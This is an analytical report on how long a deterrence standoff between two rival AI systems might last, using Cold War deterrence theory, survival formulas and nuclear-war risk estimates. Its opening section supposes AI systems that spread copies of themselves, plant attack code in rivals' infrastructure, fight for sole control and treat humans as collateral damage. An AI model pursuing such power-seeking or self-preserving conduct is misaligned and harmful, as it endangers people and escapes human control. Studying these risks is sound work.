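# How long deterrence between fast-thinking AI systems could last before an accident or misjudgement ends it

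## Deterrence between AI systems and what counts as failure

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The idea is old, but most of the theory dates from the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. President Kennedy gave the official American version in his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) called one of the most authoritative statements of the policy. The policy required enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences to "inflict unacceptable losses upon him".

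The most important condition is that the force survives the first attack. The RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, complained that commentators kept confusing a force's destructive power with its ability to retaliate. One journalist had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a rival with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving the opening attack at about one in a million, even with the aircraft dispersed and sheltered. A force deters only if it can run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its target.

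When each side can wipe out the other's forces by striking first, both have a reason to hurry. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a Western gun duel, in which waiting is the riskiest thing either man can do. A protected ability to strike back removes the reason to hurry, because the side that strikes first still suffers catastrophic damage and the side that waits can still retaliate.

The rival also has to believe the threat, which is a problem because retaliation restores nothing that the first strike destroyed. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Schelling observed that the harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out its threat need not matter much, provided the other side believes the threat. A threat also needs a matching promise of restraint, because a rival that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to hold back. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote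 that the pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does.

### Two AI systems in place of two states

Two AI systems whose aims conflict could be in the same position as the two states. Each could destroy the data centres, chips and power supply the other runs on, or break its control of money, networks and factories, but would suffer similar damage in return. A system might protect its ability to retaliate by keeping copies of itself in many places, or by hiding attack code in the rival's infrastructure in advance. Here, a standoff is a period in which two such rivals refrain from attack because each can retaliate.

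If deterrence between AI systems failed, people would suffer much of the damage despite having made none of the threats. The philosopher Goldstein (2025) notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may be in cities, where attacking them would also harm residents. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several would probably be safer for humanity, but that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting between the systems.

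A standoff may not form in the first place. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful system wins outright if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to build a defence. With an average attack time of 30 units, a lag of 15 and a defence time of 3, and modest uncertainty about each, they put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner is close to certain. They give provisional reasons to expect long lags and slow defences, which would make a standoff less likely. How long a standoff would last matters only if the second system builds its defence in time.

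In those worlds the systems still have to choose whether to attack, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the choice as a comparison of expected values. If *p* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Invented numbers can illustrate how deterrence affects this inequality. Suppose the attacker values winning at 100 and continued coexistence at 60. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than coexistence, any chance of success justifies attacking. If it values failure at 50, it needs a chance above 20 per cent. If failure brings retaliation that it values at −1,000, it needs a chance above 96 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that one should almost always expect an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Deterrence supplies that penalty,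 but in this example it fails against an attacker that puts its chance of success above 96 per cent.

### The event to estimate

Any estimate of how long a standoff lasts needs a definite end point. In this report, deterrence fails when either side starts a large attack, whether or not anyone intended it. A large attack is one that would destroy much of what the rival runs on or controls, which is what the threats are meant to prevent. The first such attack counts as failure regardless of who wins afterwards or how much survives.

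Skirmishes do not count as a failure of deterrence. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other along the Ussuri river, and both countries had nuclear weapons, but neither launched a nuclear attack. The equivalents for AI systems might be theft of data, intrusion into a rival's network or sabotage of a single site. Skirmishes still matter to the estimate of how long deterrence lasts, because they make a larger attack more likely. Wohlstetter objected to the view that small wars are likely and general war is not, because every local clash between great powers raises the danger of general war. A skirmish is therefore one way for a crisis to begin, where a crisis is a period of raised tension in which either side seriously considers attack.

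AI systems may find it harder than states did to keep a skirmish from becoming a large attack. Goldstein models restraint in war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States have used coastlines, borders and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons as limits that both sides recognise. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would share any such limits. His worry probably applies less to two AI systems, since they would resemble each other more than either resembles a country, but they would have no history of observed limits to rely on.

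A standoff can also end peacefully, through agreement, merger or disarmament. Such an ending does not count as a failure, and it removes any later chance of one.

### Accident, misreading and miscalculation

Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that a nuclear sword hung over everyone by a thread that could be cut "at any moment by accident or miscalculation or by madness" (Miller Center transcript). Two months earlier, he had warned Americans about misjudgement of the other side's intentions (speech excerpted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). These dangers work differently, so it helps to distinguish them.

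An accident is a harmful act that nobody with authority chose, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised action. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion.

A misreading is a false belief about what the rival is doing or intends. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If his superiors had taken it for a real attack, they might have retaliated.

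A miscalculation is a deliberate step that leads to war because one side wrongly predicted the other's response. Nikita Khrushchev came close to one in 1962, when he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, wrongly expecting President Kennedy to accept them.

The three can overlap, as when one side mistakes the other's accident for an opening strike. Measures against one can also make another more likely. Wohlstetter pointed out that scattering weapons and decentralising control over them helps a force survive attack but raises problems of accidents. An AI system that spreads copies of itself widely, each with authority to retaliate, would face the same trade-off, because its rival could hardly disarm it but any one faulty copy could start a war.

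### Why rational rivals might still fight

None of the three covers a deliberate attack by a clear-headed rival with correct beliefs about what will follow. Such an attack would also be a deterrence failure, but at first sight it is hard to see why one would ever happen. Because war is destructive, two rivals that both know this should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) used a small example to show why war between rational parties is puzzling. Two parties are dividing $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each side at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. If war cost each side $200, even a party certain of victory would expect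 to lose $100 by fighting, so both would prefer any split to war. Nuclear deterrence is roughly like this second case. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to identify what stops them from settling, and Fearon found two convincing answers.

One is private information. If both parties in the $20 version feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. The room for a deal vanishes even if each side rates its own chances at only 70 per cent. The parties cannot easily solve this by comparing notes, because each gains by exaggerating its strength and some strengths disappear once disclosed. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not explain to Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's defences would be in the same position, because revealing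 the flaw would let the rival repair it. Private information can also undermine a very large threat, because a system that secretly believes it can disable the other side's retaliation no longer expects to pay the $200.

The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists that both prefer to war but neither can trust the other to keep it. A large advantage to striking first creates one. If shooting first lifts a side's chance of winning from 29 to 71 per cent, with war still costing $20, each side expects $51 from attacking, and again $100 will not stretch to both. (Fearon also allowed that some stakes might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems as well.)

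Shifting power also creates a motive to attack. Fearon has two sides bargain over the same prize again and again while one of them grows stronger. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is 50 per cent now and 70 per cent from the next period on, and both sides value each period at 90 per cent of the one before, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10 times one period's prize. If war would do the declining side damage equal to one period's prize, it can expect 4 from fighting at once. The most generous peace available gives it everything this period and then whatever its stronger rival chooses to leave it, which is worth 2.8 in total, so it fights. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. In this example, attacking stops being worthwhile once the damage to the declining side exceeds 4, so a big enough threat of retaliation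 can deter even a declining rival. The threat has to stay big enough as the balance of power shifts, though, and a rival that expects its own retaliatory force to become useless next year has a motive to use it this year.

Goldstein applies this account to AI, with humanity as the other party. He expects information to be poor because nobody can translate a benchmark score into a chance of victory, AI systems are hard to interpret and behave unpredictably in new settings, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He expects power to shift quickly and in jumps, as new abilities appear suddenly with scale and AI systems improve their successors. Some bargains would themselves shift power, since a deal that lets one side improve itself a little also lets it become a little stronger. Most of this also applies to a contest between two AI systems. His point that humans and AI systems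 may analyse the same evidence in very different ways applies less well, since two AI systems might reason alike.

AI systems might be better than governments at keeping deterrence stable, a possibility that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take seriously in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022). They might let a rival inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But building more transparent successors takes time that a system in a race may not have, and systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can prove their intentions. Transparency also doesn't help if each side has already committed itself to incompatible demands without knowing what the other would do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that these failures come from incentives, so greater ability may not fix them by default. That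 seems right for the early years of a standoff, but it is less clear for two mature systems with time to design a solution.

### A threat that nearly always works

All of this concerns a single confrontation, in which deterrence can look very strong. But if a threat holds in 999 crises out of 1,000, and the crises are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Whether a standoff lasts therefore depends on the number of crises as well as the odds in each, and two systems that think far faster than people may go through many more crises in a calendar year than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

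No standoff of this kind has ever existed, so there is no observed failure rate. Every estimate of how long one would last is extrapolated from nuclear-armed states with human leaders, from automated systems with much less at stake, or from AI models in invented crises.

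## Turning a failure rate into a survival time

The calculation for 1,000 crises works for any risk that repeats. Let p be the chance of deterrence failure in one period, which could be a crisis, a year or a day. The chance of getting through one period is then 1 − p. If p stays the same and no period affects another, the chance of getting through n periods is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of failure somewhere along the way is

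1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the cryptographer Hellman explained the formula with a game in which a player keeps tossing a coin and dies the first time it lands heads. The chance of death is 50 per cent on the first toss, 75 per cent by the second and 99.9999 per cent by the twentieth. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the player usually survives more turns, but the chance of death still rises from 16.7 per cent on the first pull to 97.4 per cent by the twentieth.

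If the risk of failure is a constant 1 per cent a year, a standoff has about a 50 per cent chance of failing by year 69, 63 per cent by year 100 and 87 per cent by year 200. Adding up the yearly chances would give 100 per cent by year 100. That is too high because a standoff can fail only once, so the risk in year 80 matters only if the standoff lasts that long. Adding is a good approximation when the total is small. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), Hellman adds 0.1 per cent a year to get roughly 10 per cent a century, close to the exact figure of 9.5 per cent.

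Chance that a standoff has failed, for a constant yearly chance of failure:

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | year 693 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% | year 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% | year 34 |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | year 7 |

Failures can happen at any moment, so a continuous version of the formula is often handier. Suppose the failure rate is k per year, and cut each year into m equal slices with a chance k/m of failure in each. As the slices get thinner, the chance of surviving for t years approaches

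exp(−k × t),

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime, 0.69/k. The mean lifetime, averaged over many standoffs with the same rate, is 1/k. At 1 per cent a year the median is 69 years and the mean is 100. The mean is longer because a few standoffs last for centuries and pull it up, and 63 per cent of standoffs fail before they reach it. A risk of "one war in 1,000 years" is therefore no promise of 1,000 years of peace, even if the risk never changes.

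If the failure rate is constant, the time a standoff has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. At 1 per cent a year, a standoff that has lasted 50 years still has a median of 69 years to go. The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this to radioactive decay and calculated how long the chance of survival stays high. It stays above 90 per cent for about a seventh of the median lifetime, and above 99 per cent for about a seventieth. A standoff with a median lifetime of 69 years therefore has a 90 per cent chance of lasting about ten years, and a 99 per cent chance of lasting about one.

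### When nobody knows the rate

These calculations assume a known failure rate, but nobody knows the rate for any real standoff. In a 2005 survey by the office of Senator Richard Lugar, 79 respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent (Scouras, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2019). Hellman estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war only to within an order of magnitude, at roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent a year (*Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, 2020). The chance of getting through a century without such a war is 74 per cent at the low end of that range and 5 per cent at the high end.

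When the yearly risk is uncertain, putting its average into the formula underestimates the chance of surviving a long period. Suppose a standoff's yearly risk of failure is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. Its chance of lasting 200 years is 82 per cent at the low rate and just under 2 per cent at the high one, so its overall chance is about 42 per cent. Putting the average rate, 1.05 per cent, into the formula gives only 12 per cent.

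The gap is easier to see with 1,000 standoffs, 500 at each rate. After 200 years about 418 would remain, 409 of them low-risk and 9 high-risk. The average rate of 1.05 per cent is correct in the first year, when the two groups are the same size. But the high-risk standoffs fail sooner, so the average rate among the survivors falls to 0.34 per cent after 100 years and 0.14 per cent after 200. Averaging the rates first leaves out this change in the mix, so the survival probability should be calculated at each rate and then averaged.

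A single standoff has only one failure rate, but beliefs about that rate should shift in the same way. Surviving a century is about seven times as likely at 0.1 per cent a year as at 2 per cent, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after a century of peace, favour the lower one by about seven to one. The standoff has not become any safer in that time; as Ord explained in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), only the observer's knowledge has changed.

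Ord also worked out a more general case, in which the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The chance of surviving to time t is then

(1 − exp(−K × t)) / (K × t).

With a maximum rate of 2 per cent a year, this gives 25 per cent survival over 200 years, against 14 per cent for a known rate of 1 per cent. Over long periods the curve falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than an exponential, because the rate might be very close to zero. If the rate has a minimum above zero, the curve eventually becomes exponential again, at that minimum rate.

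Long-run survival estimates therefore depend heavily on how much credence the very low rates deserve, which is very hard to measure. In the two-rate example, lowering the probability of the 0.1 per cent rate from one half to one tenth reduces the chance of lasting 200 years from 42 to 10 per cent. The choice of averaging method hardly matters over short periods, and over ten years the two methods give survival chances of 90.4 and 90.0 per cent.

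The same effect can make a group of systems seem to improve with age when none of them does. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes it in disk drives. When a fleet mixes drives with different constant failure rates, its overall failure rate falls over time because the weaker drives fail first.

The same problem arises in research on AI agents. Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. He withdrew this suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found a falling rate for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or even rising ones, could produce the same kind of curve. A long peace across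 several pairs of rivals would therefore be weak evidence that deterrence gets steadier with practice.

### When crises depend on one another

The formula also assumes that the periods are independent, and crises often aren't. Whether or not they are, the chance of surviving a series of crises is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first, and so on. Independence allows the formula to use the same figure at every step, regardless of what came before. Without independence, the overall chance of survival can be higher or lower than the formula gives, depending on what links the crises.

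The chance of at least one failure over many crises is usually lower when the failures share a cause than when they are independent. Suppose each of 100 crises carries a 10 per cent chance of war. If the crises are independent, war at some point is practically certain. But if the 10 per cent is the chance that both systems share a flaw that always leads to war, and war never happens without it, the chance of war over all 100 crises is still 10 per cent, and all of that risk comes in the first crisis.

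AI systems may be closer to this second case than people are. Zhao describes two extremes for an agent that repeatedly attempts tasks of a given length, with an average success rate of S. Two attempts at the same task both succeed with probability S squared if every task is equally hard, but with probability S if the agent either always or never solves a given task. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who studied repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. They found that an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. If crises work like tasks, a system that handles one kind of crisis well will probably handle it well nearly every time. But surviving a thousand crises of that kind would give little reassurance about a kind it had never faced.

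Risk can also cluster in time. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, judges that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 per cent of all the nuclear risk in 66 years, in 0.13 per cent of the time, which makes it about 80 times as dangerous as the average month. If the pattern of risk over time is fixed, survival depends only on the total risk, so spreading that total evenly over the 66 years gives the same chance of surviving the whole period, but a badly wrong estimate for almost any single month.

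The unknown-rate effect also applies when the number of crises is uncertain. For the same average number, bunching crises into some centuries raises the average chance of surviving a century. If each crisis has a 10 per cent chance of failure and every century brings exactly ten, the chance of survival is 35 per cent. If half of all centuries bring 20 crises and the other half bring none, the average is still ten, but the chance of survival rises to 56 per cent, because the centuries without crises are completely safe and deterrence can still fail only once in the others.

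One crisis can also change the odds in the next. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) compares human interactions to loaded dice rather than coin flips, and argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. But a crisis can also leave both sides more suspicious, with more weapons on alert. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and grows by a tenth of its current value with each crisis, the chance of getting through 20 crises is 56 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent. There is some evidence of rising risk in AI agents working through long production tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that failure became more likely as steps accumulated, and advised planning for worse results than a formula that treats steps as independent would give. Those tasks were not confrontations, so the finding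 is more useful as a reason to doubt the formula than as a forecast for standoffs.

Causes of failure can also make each other worse. Failure rates from separate causes can simply be added only if the causes are independent, an assumption that, according to the study of disk drives, cannot be confirmed from its records. Suppose war requires a serious false alarm during a period of high tension, and that each occurs in one year out of ten. If they are unrelated, they coincide in 1 per cent of years. If tension puts forces on alert and raises the chance of a false alarm to one half, they coincide in 5 per cent. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came during a period of high tension. According to Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, the Soviet leadership then believed that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike.

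### Whether failure is certain in the end

Some writers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the formula, that nuclear war is inevitable. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist. Hellman argued in 1985 that nuclear war was inevitable for as long as countries relied on deterrence, however small the risk at any moment. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman later compared deterrence to playing Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chamber revolver. The player has about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month and might well live for several years, but will eventually be shot.

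Failure is certain eventually if there is some yearly risk that never falls and the standoff never ends peacefully. Hellman went too far in 1985 when he added that it makes no difference whether the probability varies over time, since a risk that falls fast enough can leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. Failure may also take a very long time. At one chance in a million a year, it takes about 693,000 years to reach even odds. The Strategist repeats an example in which a 1 per cent risk every 40 years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. The formula gives 87 per cent, and 8,000 years is in any case further ahead than most people would plan.

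Scouras wrote in 2019 that even a very low yearly risk, if it does not decrease, makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. In a later essay, *Reflections*, he calls projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more "inherently suspect" because the world changes too quickly. He considers a risk that never declines improbable, so he thinks calculations that assume one need rethinking. This is compatible with his 2019 statement, which only describes what would follow if the risk did not decrease.

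His objection is a good reason to distrust a forecast for 2200, but a weaker one to expect safety, because change can also raise the risk. Graves counts five states with nuclear weapons in 1970 and nine from 2006 onwards, and concludes that any model that assumes a constant or declining risk is probably wrong.

Hellman accepts that the risk has varied enormously in the past. He defends a constant rate by arguing that nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come, which makes a model with no variation over time "perhaps the only one possible". This seems right about timing, because there is no basis for giving future years different risks if each is equally likely to bring a crisis. But the size of the risk is also unknown, which calls for a range of rates, and a range produces the slower-falling survival curve instead of a single exponential.

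The formula is most useful for checking whether a proposed rate makes sense and for comparing rates. Graves uses it to reject a constant 7 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, the top of one published range, because that rate would have made war 99 per cent likely between 1949 and 2019. The formula also shows that halving a constant rate doubles the median lifetime, whatever the rate was.

It is much less reliable as a forecast far beyond the period that supplied the data. Hamilton compared two curves that fit the AI-agent results about equally well, and Ord pointed out that they differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task that agents could complete with 99 per cent reliability. A survival curve for standoffs would rest on far less data. Scouras's limit of about a decade is also a judgement about how quickly the nuclear world changes. Two AI systems that kept redesigning themselves could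 make an estimate of their failure rate out of date much sooner, perhaps within months.

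## Estimating the yearly failure rate from the nuclear record

The nuclear standoff is the closest precedent for a standoff between AI systems, and the simplest way to estimate its failure rate is to count failures. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949, and nobody has used one in war in the 77 years since.

The 77 years without a nuclear exchange put an upper limit on the yearly failure rate. If the risk had been a constant 4 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would have been only about 4 per cent. Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that would give the record a 5 per cent chance, which here is 3.8 per cent a year. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of years without a failure, which gives almost the same limit (3/77, or 3.9 per cent).

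The nuclear record sets no lower limit on the yearly failure rate and does little to distinguish between low rates. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear exchange is 46 per cent if the rate is 1 per cent a year, 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent and 99 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent. People who believed either of the last two rates would have expected this outcome, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Reducing the upper limit to 1 per cent would take 300 years without an exchange, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000.

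A single best estimate depends on the prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each rate was before looking at the record. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent a year as equally likely gives an average of 1.3 per cent after 77 years without a failure. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent, and gives an average of 0.6 per cent from the same record.

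Starting the count in 1945 adds one nuclear war, the American bombing of Japan. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) calculates the resulting rate as one war in 72 years, or 1.4 per cent a year, but rejects it because Japan had no nuclear weapons, so there was no nuclear deterrence to fail. The paper also warns that the absence of nuclear war since then may make the risk look too low, because a large enough war would have left nobody alive to estimate it.

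Hellman's range of 0.3 to 3 per cent a year for full-scale nuclear war rests partly on the same record. The record supports his ruling out 10 per cent a year, because the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate is less than one in 500. He rules out 0.1 per cent by intuition. At that rate, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war, which seems too optimistic to him and to most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled.

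### Hellman's chain of events

Hellman uses the Concorde to argue for counting partial failures as well as complete ones. Before July 2000 no Concorde had had a fatal crash, so by its record it was the safest airliner, but a single crash then made it statistically the most dangerous. Its tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The first two steps of the fatal accident had therefore happened before, and an analyst could have warned of the danger before the crash.

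In 2008 Hellman applied this method to nuclear war. He considered only crises over Cuba, as *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains, and broke the path to nuclear use into three links:

- **An initiating event.** He found three in the 50 years from 1960, or 6 per cent a year: American missiles in Turkey, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe.
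- **A major crisis.** Only the missiles in Turkey led to one, so he put the chance at one third. That gives a Cuban crisis in 2 per cent of years.
- **Nuclear use.** He put the chance that such a crisis would cross the nuclear threshold at 10 to 50 per cent.

Multiplying the three gives 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. Hellman's original version had a further link, from first use to full-scale war, and Baum and colleagues report that he also gave this a probability of 10 to 50 per cent. Including it puts the risk of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman compared this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure.

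Hellman acknowledges that the chance of a crisis leading to nuclear use is guesswork, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ever done so. He relied on the views of participants in the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because Kennedy's advisers knew nothing of the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and gave too little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That argument is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. With Bundy's figure, the chain gives a 0.02 per cent yearly chance of nuclear use, a tenth of Hellman's lower bound.

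The estimates for the two earlier links are also less certain than they look. Multiplied together, they give one crisis in 50 years whether there were three initiating events or thirty, as long as only one became a crisis. A single crisis in 50 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 per cent a year. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that Hellman should have used ranges for these links too.

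Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin and every other place where a war might have started. It is a lower bound only if his guess at the probability of the last link in the chain of events is not too high.

Graves used an even shorter list, with only the Cuban crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. These were 21 years apart, and no third incident had occurred in the 36 years to 2019, which gives one completed gap in 57 years of observation. Graves combined this with a guess at the chance that such an incident leads to war, and estimated an 11 per cent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3 per cent a year.

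### War by false alarm

Hellman's chain does not separate deliberate escalation from error. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates only the risk that the United States or Russia would launch after mistaking a false alarm for an attack.

The estimate follows the American warning procedure step by step. When a sensor detects a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check it. If a second type of sensor also detects it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident the attack is real, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a response. The time available ranges from half an hour to almost nothing, depending on where the missiles seem to come from.

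| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of Cuban events |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The 1962 crisis |
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American data, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None in four years, two in each of three years | The same data |
| Chance that leaders launch | A wide spread of values | No launch has ever happened |

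A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk for each draw. The median risk was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times lowers the median to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

The range is wide mainly because there is almost no data for some of the most important inputs. Barrett and colleagues gave the chance that leaders launch a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely. With that prior, an event that has not happened in n opportunities gets an average probability of 1/(n + 2). If leaders had faced three convincing false alarms without launching, the estimated chance of their launching after a fourth would be 20 per cent. Halving the number of false alarms cuts the estimated risk by less than half, because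 leaders have then survived fewer alarms and the estimated chance of a launch after each one is higher.

Barrett and colleagues say that some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the total may still be too low because they left out many ways for the system to fail. They recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. One trend is that the risk falls when there is more time to decide. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that the missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

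They also assume that false alarms are as frequent in a crisis as in calm. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a model by Schelling in which a state that fears a surprise attack switches on extra warning systems that may be less reliable. This makes the state less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to see one that isn't there. If Schelling was right, false alarms are more common in a crisis, when leaders are most inclined to believe them, and the estimate for crises is too low.

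### Adding up the routes to war

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated how likely nuclear war had been over the 44 years of the Cold War, trying to include several routes to war.

To estimate the chance that a crisis escalates, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's odds for Cuba, which gave a starting figure of 21 per cent. Because the world survived both Cuba and a group of other crises that he judged about as dangerous in total as a second Cuba, he lowered the figure to 7.5 per cent for each, or 14 per cent for both.

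For mishaps, he scored false alarms and accidents by how easily someone could have mistaken them for an attack. By his reading, only one, the 1983 alarm, had led to that mistake. From this he got a figure of 35 per cent, which drops to 15 per cent without the 1983 alarm.

A large conventional war could also have turned nuclear. Lundgren started from a historical rate of 2.5 per cent a year for wars among the great powers, reduced it to allow for deterrence, and assumed that 65 per cent of such wars would have gone nuclear. The resulting estimate was 19 per cent.

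Counting only the crises and mishaps that happened, he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 44 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year. For someone who didn't know in advance how many crises there would be, or that no large conventional war would break out, he put it at 61 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year. Halving or doubling all ten of his main assumptions in the same direction gives a range of 16 to 95 per cent for the second figure, or roughly 0.4 to 6.5 per cent a year.

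Part of the gap between the two totals comes from lucky timing. From the mid-1970s both sides were under pressure to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrived, and no crisis like Cuba happened after that. Lundgren estimates that the Cuban crisis had a 14 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, and that the same crisis under launch on warning would have had a 37 per cent chance. It is plausible that launch on warning would raise the risk, but the size of the increase depends on probabilities he chose by judgement.

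Baum and colleagues drew the most complete map of the routes to nuclear war and then declined to put a number on it. They describe 14 scenarios in two groups, which they combine as

rate of war = (rate of serious threats × chance that one prompts a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that one prompts "retaliation").

The first term covers six scenarios, in which a state escalates, intentionally or inadvertently, from a crisis, a conventional war of its own or a proxy war. The second term covers the other eight, which include technical glitches, misread military exercises and stray nuclear explosions that look like the start of an attack.

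Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents to help estimate the two rates. The two chances depend on how close each incident came to war, but some historians see many narrow escapes since 1945 and others see none. The team concluded that estimating the probabilities would take "considerable guesswork" and that the result would probably be quite wrong. This is a fair criticism of Hellman and Lundgren, who both filled the same gap by judgement, and of the earlier model that two of the team's three members had built.

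### What experts and forecasters expect

Survey estimates are also guesses, but they come from more people. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, the two medians are about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

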